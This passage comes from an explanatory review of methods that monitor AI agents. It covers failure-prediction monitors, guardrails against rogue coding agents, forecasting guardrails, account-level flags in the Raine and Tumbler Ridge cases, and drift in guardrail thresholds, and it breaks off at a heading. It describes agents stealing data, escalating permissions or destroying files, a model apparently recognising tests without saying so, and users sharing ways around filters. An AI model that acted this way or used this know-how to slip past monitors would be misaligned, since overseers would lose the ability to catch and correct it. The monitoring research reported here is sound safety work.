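1. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each has a 50% chance of success. An estimate of 50% for each is calibrated, and the product is 25%. The real chance of completing the task is 50%.
2. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still has a 50% chance and the product is still 25%. The real chance is now 0.

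The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Over a long task, the product of the steps' success probabilities can be far from the real chance that the whole task succeeds. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the product is 36%. But the real chance is 95% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0% if exactly one step fails in every run and is equally likely to be any of the 20. Calibrated estimates for each step are compatible with any chance from 0% to 95%.

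Multiplication works if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. That chance is harder to estimate, because the record may not show early mistakes and few long runs get far without one. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that step outcomes were positively correlated for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, the simple product, which treats steps as independent, underestimated the chance of getting that far without a failed step.

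The argument assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Agents retry failed calls and abandon bad searches, so a run can succeed despite several failed steps. Redefining a successful step as one after which the task can still succeed would solve this problem, but identifying such a step requires knowing what the monitor is meant to predict.

### Adding behaviour to uncertainty

An agent can fail while its token probabilities look healthy, for example by confidently repeating the same useless lookup. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine uncertainty with three signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour. The risk at step *t* is the largest of four numbers:

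$$r_t = \max\big(U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}\big).$$

- $U_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the words that carry content. It leaves out common function words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
- $D_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition. It multiplies similarity in meaning by overlap in wording, for whichever recent message gives the highest result. Suppose two messages have a similarity of 0.95. If they share 90% of their words, the score is 0.86. If they describe different flights in the same format and share 40%, it is 0.38.
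- $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- $D_{\text{user}}$ is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ put the behavioural measures on a comparable scale. The run's score combines the average risk of its riskiest steps with the risk of the single riskiest step, so a few risky steps still raise the score when most steps are ordinary.

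The two difference measures are fairly crude. A short command and a long, correct table of results may differ widely in meaning, and a user who changes the subject isn't necessarily unhappy.

Tayebati and colleagues report that TRACER improved AUROC on τ²-bench by up to 37% over earlier methods. The gains were smaller when Ma and colleagues tested it with six open models on customer-service, command-line and general research tasks. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the model, and was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of plain entropy. Their own method, RUPA, links each step to the earlier ones it depends on and passes uncertainty along those links. It added another 0.02 to 0.05. (They were testing a rival to their own method, which is a reason for some caution.)

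These averages are for complete runs. Ma and colleagues also compared methods on partial runs by one model, and RUPA ranked failures better than the other methods did.

### Learning from past outcomes

A monitor can also learn what failing runs look like without using the agent's uncertainty. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of past runs, using only each run's final result as a label.

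The system turns each step into a short record of the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and any error status. It converts the record's words into numbers and represents the step as a mixture of 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A small recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each step, then estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. Setting this limit to three steps trains the system to recognise imminent failure, while removing the limit trains it to predict failure at any later point.

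Huang and colleagues set each alarm threshold using separate successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They tested the monitor on web tasks (WebArena), customer service (τ²-bench), tasks that supply the agent with written skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). Averaged over all the windows they tried, the detection rate was lowest on WebArena, at 56%, and highest on τ²-bench, at 93%.

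The table shows the shortest and longest windows. Lead time is the average share of the run remaining at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Window | Detection rate | Lead time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| WebArena | unlimited | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 12% |
| τ²-bench | unlimited | 88% | 55% | 11% |
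| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| SkillsBench | unlimited | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench | unlimited | 88% | 62% | 11% |

The near-perfect detection on τ²-bench gave about two or three steps of warning. One older anomaly detector flagged every failure on three benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. Averaged over the windows, PrefixGuard's lead was 15% to 39% of the run, compared with 3% to 12% for the older methods.

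The method performs worst on WebArena. With the three-step window, it missed nearly half of the failures, and its average lead time was under half a step. On τ²-bench, its false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% budget in every training run and with every window.

With the unlimited window, the monitor raised its first alarm an average of 20% to 39% of the way through the failing runs it caught. This is much earlier than in the web-research results. A likely reason is that every task in the test data also appears in the training data. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and the dataset contains 34,397 runs, or nearly 400 per task. The data also mixes runs by strong and weak models. A monitor that recognised a hard task, or the habits of a weak agent, could therefore predict failure before anything had gone wrong.

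This can still be useful to an operator whose agents do the same jobs every day. But it's more like knowing how often a type of job fails than noticing trouble in a particular run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unfamiliar tasks or agents.

### When the telling evidence appears

All these methods would struggle if failing runs looked normal for most of their length. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the software company Intuit tested for this by having three language models read complete failed runs and rate every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The runs covered customer support, appointment booking, attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, and two kinds of agent task.

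Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more. The first such turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through, or at 63% and 69% for the agent tasks alone. Human annotators found the same pattern in 50 of the runs, and their ratings correlated with the models' at 0.49 to 0.74.

These judges knew how each run ended, and hindsight may have drawn their attention to the final turns. An early decision that made failure inevitable could also look harmless to a reader. Ma and colleagues, however, located the riskiest step in each failed run and found these steps scattered throughout the runs rather than clustered near the end. They used an automatic risk score, so their result depends on whether that score is right.

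Baidya and colleagues built a monitor for evidence that is rare and arrives late. One part estimates the chance of failure from everything so far, and it reacts early but isn't very accurate. A second part learns from only the final results of past runs which turns tend to decide the outcome, and it tracks the strongest evidence seen so far. With a simple threshold for raising the alarm, adding the second part raised the best accuracy on customer support from 0.70 to 0.81. On the agent tasks, the gain was only about two percentage points.

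The harder problem is when to stop waiting. The researchers' stopping rule, α-STOP, chooses after each turn between raising an alarm and continuing. It learns to maximise

$$\alpha \times (\text{reward for a correct prediction}) - (1-\alpha)\times(\text{cost of delay}).$$

A high value of $\alpha$ gives accuracy more weight, so the monitor tends to wait, while a low value makes it act sooner on weaker evidence. The operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining the monitor, for example to get earlier alarms during a risky period. During training, the monitor first learns to imitate a fixed threshold and then continues learning by trial and error.

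On a single measure that rewards both accuracy and earliness across a range of settings, α-STOP scored 1% to 14% higher than a fixed threshold applied to the same predictions. It scored 3% to 16% higher than the best of three frontier language models that estimated the chance of failure after every turn. Using GPT-5.2 to make these estimates cost one to three cents per decision, over a thousand times as much as the small monitor.

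Accuracy weights missed failures and false alarms equally. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms would need to know how many failures the monitor catches within that limit, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

### Is the problem the signal or the timing?

If a run's outcome is still open at the halfway point, even a perfect monitor can't predict it well. Suppose that, at that point, half of runs have a 75% chance of eventually failing and the other half have a 50% chance, and that the monitor knows which is which. Then 62.5% of runs would fail, about the same as in the web-research experiment, and the monitor's AUROC would be only 0.63. A halfway AUROC of 0.60 could therefore mean either that the signal is bad or that the outcome can't yet be predicted well.

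Li and colleagues ran a small additional test that helps to separate these explanations. A second model, GLM-5.1, checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs as they unfolded for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. The table gives the AUROC for this monitor and for the agent's own stated confidence.

| Share of run completed | Agent's stated confidence | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
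| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Halfway through the task, there was evidence of failure that the agent's confidence didn't reflect. Using a different signal raised the halfway AUROC by 0.12, while waiting until the end raised the AUROC of the agent's own confidence by 0.37. For web research, timing looks like the larger problem, and a better measure of uncertainty is unlikely to solve it. These results come from one pair of models on one set of questions, and a stronger monitor might find more evidence halfway through.

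Coding is more promising, because the agent's early mistakes can persist and a monitor may be able to detect their effects. The best AUROC halfway through a coding task is 0.78, which is still too low for stopping the agent automatically. PrefixGuard's early alarms on command-line tasks suggest that training a monitor on past outcomes can improve on this, but only a test on tasks absent from its training data would show whether it is detecting mistakes or recognising the task.

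## What does a guardrail activation say about what happens next?

An agent's uncertainty midway through a task only weakly predicts how the task will end. Guardrail activations might be better predictors, because guardrails check the content of a request, answer or action regardless of how confident the model is. But only some of the possible explanations for an activation give an operator reason to expect more trouble in the same conversation, account or task.

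### Four kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule that searches text for a pattern or compares an action with a limit. It reacts to the form of what it checks, so a rule against commands that delete whole folders will fire on both sabotage and routine cleanup.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text or image belongs to a category such as violence or self-harm. Its score depends on how closely the input resembles those examples. If it scores one message at a time, it can miss a danger that is visible only across many messages.

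A model judge is a second language model that takes the task, the steps so far and the proposed next action as input, and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. It can distinguish the folder the user asked to delete from other folders. It requires an extra model call at every step.

Other monitors use the model's internal activations. The probes described earlier reduce these to a score. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns them into a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. The training rewards good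 reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can be wrong.

A monitor of this kind could in principle reveal a harmful plan before the model writes or does anything harmful. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That leaves less for a text-reading guardrail to check, which gives Anthropic another reason to want such a monitor. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

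### What an activation can mean

- **Harm stopped.** A guardrail blocks an agent's command to erase a customer database, and the agent goes on to finish its task safely. Nothing worse follows.
- **Harm attempted.** A user has asked for something dangerous, or an agent has tried a forbidden action. This is a fact about the past. Whether the user or agent will try again is a separate matter.
- **A harmless request misread.** 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering. The company restored the account 11 days later and apologised.
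- **A sign that worse will follow.** The activation comes before a failure and makes that failure more likely than it seemed before.

One activation can have more than one of these meanings, but only a sign of worse to come is an early warning. Nobody can recognise it from the activation alone, because it depends on later events. An activation is a warning only if

$$\Pr(\text{later failure} \mid \text{activation so far}) > \Pr(\text{later failure} \mid \text{no activation so far}).$$

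Guardrail activations help predict failure only if they are more common in failing runs before the onset of failure than in comparable stretches of healthy runs. If 30% of failing runs contain an early activation and 30% of healthy runs do too, the activation is uninformative, even though it came before nearly a third of the failures.

It is hard to measure how well guardrail activations predict failure if the system halts every run at the first activation, because nobody finds out which runs would have failed. Researchers avoid this problem by applying the guardrail to recorded runs whose outcomes are already known.

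### Alarms on misbehaving agents

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs in *StepShield* to time alarms on coding agents that depart from their assigned task and do something harmful. They collected 127 incident patterns from security databases, reports of AI failures and their own experience with deployed agents. The patterns include stealing data, gaining unauthorised permissions and destroying files. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, wrote pairs of runs for each pattern. One run in each pair completes the task faithfully, while the other goes rogue at a marked step. Four annotators with security backgrounds reviewed every run.

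The main test used 108 such pairs, based on incidents that had played no part in developing the detectors. Each detector saw one step at a time and checked the proposed action before it ran. Only the first alarm counted. If $s_r$ is the first rogue step and $s_d$ the step of the first alarm, the early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which

$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3.$$

| Guardrail | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Average first alarm |
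|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 5.0 steps before the first rogue step |
| 23 categories of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 5.3 before |
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 0.4 before |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 2.7 before |

Flagging every run at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 24%, so the pattern-based guardrail's timing was no better than chance.

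Its average alarm came five steps before the agent went rogue, which might look like an excellent lead time. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for such alarms and treat them as false. The faithful runs support that decision. Over three-quarters of the pattern-based guardrail's alarms on rogue runs came before the first rogue step, which is roughly 70 of the 108 runs. It also raised an alarm in 84 of the 108 faithful runs. Its early alarms were therefore no more common when trouble was coming. (The comparison is a little unfair to the guardrail, since a faithful run gives it the whole run in which to raise an alarm.)

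The model judge's early alarms don't look like warnings either. It flagged seven runs before the first rogue step, about 7% of its detections, and it raised false alarms on six faithful runs.

StepShield's design should produce this result, because the runs in each pair are meant to differ only in the violation, so the earlier steps contain no warning signs. An agent that went rogue on its own might behave differently before the violation, but StepShield can't show whether it would.

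The judge's median alarm came on the first rogue step. Because the judge checks each action before it runs, the system can still prevent the harm. Alarms were late more often for subtle violations. When the judge detected a rogue run, its alarm came within the three-step window every time for supply-chain attacks, destructive actions and hijacked computing resources, but 78% of the time for stolen data and 72% for unauthorised permissions. These percentages are rough because each category has only about 18 rogue runs.

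The combined guardrail shows the danger of using rules that take little compute as a first filter. The patterns classified many steps before the judge could check them, and the guardrail raised false alarms on 44% of faithful runs. On a larger collection in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, Felicia and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% for the patterns alone. Real logs are messier than these generated runs, so the judge would probably do worse in production.

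### When a limit never fires

Hard limits on an agent's actions are easier to interpret because the operator knows what triggered them. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tested 15 open models on managing a load balancer, the software that divides incoming requests among servers. About a third of the servers were faulty and returned errors on 5% of requests. Every ten seconds, the model read the error rates and could change a server's share of the traffic, take it out of service or put it back.

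Fixed rules allowed the model at most three actions at a time, and only one of them could remove a server. The rules also stopped it from changing a server's traffic weight, set on a scale from 1 to 100, by more than 50 points at once. Over 224 ten-minute runs, the rules activated on 1.63% of steps. Of the 194 activations, 120 were for weight changes that were too large and 62 were for trying to remove several servers at once.

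A few models caused a disproportionate share of the activations. The limits fired on 5.2% of steps for Qwen3.5 0.8B and 3.3% for Qwen3.5 2B, two small models that sometimes took healthy servers out of service. In its worst run, the 2B model caused nearly eight times as many errors as doing nothing would have, even with all the limits in force. But a high rate did not always indicate a bad controller. The limits fired on 4.0% of steps for the larger Qwen3 30B-A3B, which never removed a healthy server and reduced errors about as much as the best models did.

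A rate of zero was just as ambiguous. Gemma 4 E4B identified exactly the faulty servers in every run and never triggered a limit. Granite 4.0 350M never triggered one either, because it did almost nothing and removed no servers in eight runs.

Inaction, the most common mistake, triggered no limit. Together, the models left 93 faulty servers in service and removed 34 healthy ones. In 149 runs, a model at some point identified exactly the faulty servers, but in 83 of these it had reversed that decision by the end. These reversals also triggered no limit, because putting a server back was always allowed. A determined adversary may likewise trigger no guardrail.

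The activation rate also depended on the task, rising from 0.56% of steps with three servers to 2.38% with nine. In the three-server task, only one server was faulty, and no model tried to remove two at once. Removing two together was reasonable with nine servers because three were faulty, but the rules forbade it.

These comparisons help an operator decide which models to distrust, but they don't show whether an activation early in a run means that the same run will end badly. Testing that would require comparing the later error rates of runs with and without an early activation, using the same model and number of servers.

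### Forecasting harm from a partial answer

A guardrail can also try to predict harm directly. Most guardrails that check an answer as it appears look for the first point at which the text is already harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These guardrails might not flag it, because no instruction has appeared yet. The paper's guardrail, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be.

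They trained it as follows.

1. They cut an existing answer off partway through.
2. Four language models each wrote four continuations of the partial answer.
3. An existing guardrail scored each of the 16 completed answers for harmfulness, from 0 to 1.
4. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the user's request and the partial answer alone.

If *x* is the request, $y_{\le t}$ the answer up to token *t*, and $\mathcal O$ the guardrail's score for an answer completed with continuation $\tilde y^{(m)}$, the target is

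$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}\mathcal O\big(x,\ y_{\le t}\,\|\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. A partial answer containing only the word "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when the original answer turned out to be harmful. Once trained, StreamGuard needs no continuations, so it can run while the model is generating its answer.

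The researchers tested it on 813 harmful answers against Qwen3Guard, a guardrail trained to find the point where an answer becomes harmful. These are the results for the largest version of each:

| Guardrail | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of harmless answers whose wording resembles that of harmful ones.

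Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the answer became unsafe, because annotators marked only the sentence and not the exact point within it. This standard is loose, since an alarm on the last word would qualify even though the user might already have read the harmful part. The 92.6% figure therefore includes both early warnings and quick detections, in unknown proportions.

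The test also offered few chances for an early warning, because in 91% of the answers the marked sentence was the first one, with no harmless sentence before it. StreamGuard's advantage came from missing fewer harmful answers, and its share of late alarms was slightly higher than Qwen3Guard's. Forecasting may have made some alarms come earlier within the marked sentence, but these figures don't measure that.

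Agents leave more time for an early warning, because a harmful outcome can take many steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to that workspace. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file.

Their guardrail, DreamGuard, is a small recurrent network like PrefixGuard's. Before every action, it estimates both the danger of that action and the risk that has built up over the run. To train the second estimate, the researchers gave each step shortly before a hazardous one a target of

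$$y_t = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}}-t-1}{\rho}\Big),$$

where $t_{\text{haz}}$ is the hazardous step and $\rho$ controls how fast the target fades as one moves back through the run. With $\rho = 2$, the last step before the hazard gets a target of 1, the one before that 0.61, and the one before that 0.37. The network therefore learns to raise its score as a hazard approaches. The system can block an action that looks dangerous in itself, or hold one when risk has accumulated.

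DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, which is closer to early warning than anything StepShield measured. The two results are compatible because StepShield's rogue agents show no sign of trouble until they depart from the task, while the file-sharing agent's earlier steps contribute to the harm.

The 96.3% isn't enough on its own, since a guardrail that halted every run at the first step would score 100%. In a test on live agents, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of task utility, a better trade-off than the other guardrails in the comparison. So it wasn't simply stopping every run, but its live performance was also far from perfect.

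### Repeated flags on one account

A rising series of flags on one account seems harder to dismiss than a single flag, which may be a mistake. A lawsuit against OpenAI describes one such series in unusual detail. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for his parents, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message he sent and flagged 377 of them for self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported the same total. The complaint also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

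OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot.

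If the alleged counts are right, flags became much more frequent before the death. The complaint also alleges that his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Flags rose about as steeply, so the share of his messages that the system flagged may have changed little. A monitor tracking flags per message could have missed an increase that was obvious in flags per week. The weekly count seems more sensible for a person in danger, but it also rises for anyone who starts using the service more.

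Whether flags reveal a trend can also depend on the threshold for review. Of the 377 messages, 181 allegedly scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. An operator who reviewed only messages that scored above 90% would have had 23 flags over several months, which might have been too few to show a trend.

The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm. If so, the latest score missed the danger, while the earlier flags still indicated that he was in crisis. This supports keeping a running record of the whole account, as the cumulative tests described earlier do for tokens.

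The model's own refusals would be a worse record, because they might become less frequent as a conversation grew longer and more dangerous. The complaint quotes an August 2025 OpenAI post admitting that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

It is also unclear what these flags would have been warning of. Many recorded distress that was already serious, and the complaint describes suicide attempts in March. Those flags detected a continuing emergency and may also have been warnings of a death. An operator would have had reason to respond to them without predicting what would happen next.

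In a second case, a flag led to a human review and a ban, but not to a call to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company's automated system had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June. Reviewers closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to the police. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

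OpenAI has since relaxed its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary writes that the company would now refer this account, because the criteria depend less on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Both cases invite hindsight. They became public because someone died, and people then looked back and found the flags. Nobody writes about the flagged accounts whose owners went on to harm no one. Suppose a company closes 20,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and two of their owners later commit an attack. Both closures will look like missed warnings, and the other 19,998 will go unnoticed. The flag could still carry information: if one in a million other users commits such an attack, the owners of the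 closed accounts are a hundred times as dangerous on average. But 9,999 in 10,000 of them would be the wrong people to report. (All these numbers are invented.)

OpenAI has begun to treat flags more explicitly as warnings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a company post from October 30, 2026, announcing that signs of possible violence in a user's recent chats would make ChatGPT more cautious about sharing information that could be misused. A user flagged by mistake then loses some detail in an answer, which is much less serious than a visit from the police.

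In the same post, OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. To find out whether its flags predict violence, OpenAI would have to follow up the accounts it flagged but didn't refer, and compare them with similar accounts it never flagged.

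## Can a change in the trigger rate across a whole service warn of trouble?

An operator can count guardrail activations across its whole service without following up individual accounts. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *The AI Ops Dashboard Nobody Builds Until It's Too Late* calls the refusal rate "a sensitive leading indicator of several failure types". It recommends an alert whenever the rate rises more than two standard deviations above its average for the previous 30 days. The post gives no data on whether failures followed such rises, and no published study appears to have tested the claim.

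The recommended rule also does badly on the post's own example, a refusal rate that creeps from 2% to 8% over three months. Suppose the rate rises by the same amount every day, with no other variation. The alert fires for about three weeks, while much of the 30-day baseline still comes from before the rise, then stops when the rate is about 3.5%. After that the baseline climbs too, and the rate settles at 1.8 standard deviations above it, too low to trigger the alert. Comparing the rate with a fixed reference period would avoid this.

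People also disagree about what a rise means. According to tianpan.co's *The Refusal Audit* (2026), safety dashboards usually present a rising refusal rate as good news, on the theory that the system is turning down more bad requests. Future AGI counts a change in such measures as drift only if the mix of incoming requests stays the same, which rarely happens in a live service.

### What the rate contains

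A guardrail flags some harmful conversations correctly and some harmless ones by mistake. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the guardrail's detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags), then the trigger rate is

$$r = \pi d + (1-\pi) f.$$

The operator observes only the trigger rate, *r*. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and its guardrail has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table shows the effect of changing these numbers.

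| | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Total flags | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 | 100 |
| Harm doubles | 1,800 | 4,990 | 6,790 | 200 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.6% | 900 | 5,994 | 6,894 | 100 |
| Harm doubles and detection halves | 900 | 4,990 | 5,890 | 1,100 |

Doubling the amount of harm adds 895 flags, and a small increase in the false-positive rate adds 999, so someone who sees only the total can't tell which of the two happened.

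If the number of harmful conversations doubles while the share the guardrail detects halves, the total number of flags falls by five and the guardrail misses eleven times as many harmful conversations. This could happen if users shared a new way around the filter, which would attract more misuse and also make it harder to detect.

Chance variation isn't the main difficulty. If conversations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is

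$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005895 \times 0.994105} \approx 77 \text{ flags}.$$

An increase of 895 is nearly 12 standard deviations, so the operator can be sure that something has changed. The operator can be just as sure of a change if a filter that triggers more easily causes an increase of 999. More traffic makes a shift easier to detect but doesn't help the operator identify its cause.

Some failures don't affect the trigger rate. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% produced no alert. This is a small collection assembled by one independent researcher. Some of the incidents are also silent by definition, because one category consists of failures in the monitoring itself.

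### Model updates can move the threshold

The false-positive rate can change even when nobody changes the guardrail. If the guardrail is an activation probe, updating the model changes the activations the probe takes as input. To measure the effect, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the same probe and threshold. They ran 18 of these tests, covering 16 updates of small public models.

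The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when they replaced the raw version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the probe now gave higher scores to both harmful and harmless prompts. On the million-conversation service above, this update would increase daily flags from about 10,500 to about 152,000.

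AUROC doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every prompt's score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts, while AUROC stays the same.

An update can also make a guardrail more permissive. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again hardly changed. On the same imaginary service, the guardrail would miss about 635 harmful conversations a day instead of 262, yet the change might look like an improvement because flags would drop from about 10,700 a day to about 900.

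The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten rises were in a group of nine tests, in all but one of which an instruction-tuned model replaced a raw one. Most of the other nine tests involved replacing one instruction-tuned model with another, which operators do more often. In that group, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the researchers fed prompts to the models, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

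Shire and Kim propose a check that an operator can run after an update without labelling any new prompts:

1. Keep the harmless prompts that were used to set the threshold *T*, along with the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of their scores.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and calculate the new mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$.
3. Estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed, treating the scores as bell curves:

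$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve more than *z* standard deviations above its mean.

4. Raise an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.33. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the threshold is only 1.66 standard deviations above the new mean. The estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.8%, which sets off the alarm.

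Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with these large shifts. Counting how many stored prompts were above the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% of the cases with large shifts and 11% of the others.

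Operators can correct this by resetting the threshold using the updated model's scores on the stored harmless prompts. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Detection may not fully recover, however. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the detection rate ended at 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the prompts came from the same population as those originally used to validate it.

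Setting the threshold on live traffic instead of stored prompts is riskier, because the traffic may contain more harm than before. One method chooses the new threshold so that the guardrail flags the same share of traffic as it did before the update. When the harmful share of the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, this method reduced the detection rate to between 20% and 32%. The guardrail still flagged the same share of prompts, although many more of them were harmful. An operator who keeps adjusting a threshold to hold the trigger rate steady therefore lets more harm through when harm increases, and sees no change in the trigger rate.

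### Published rates

Anthropic has published several trigger rates from its own services for Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails it trains on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

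The successor system refuses far less. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Most of the fall from 0.38% can't be credited to the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues also report that a system built on the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073% by the time of the comparison. In addition, the 2025 figure is for conversations, while the later ones are for queries.

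The trigger rate also depends on the traffic. The researchers set the thresholds of two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

A reader also has to know which stage of the guardrail a trigger rate describes. In the successor system, an activation probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the share that the whole system finally flagged. A dashboard could show either figure as the trigger rate, and neither separates justified flags from mistakes.

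### Claude Fable 5

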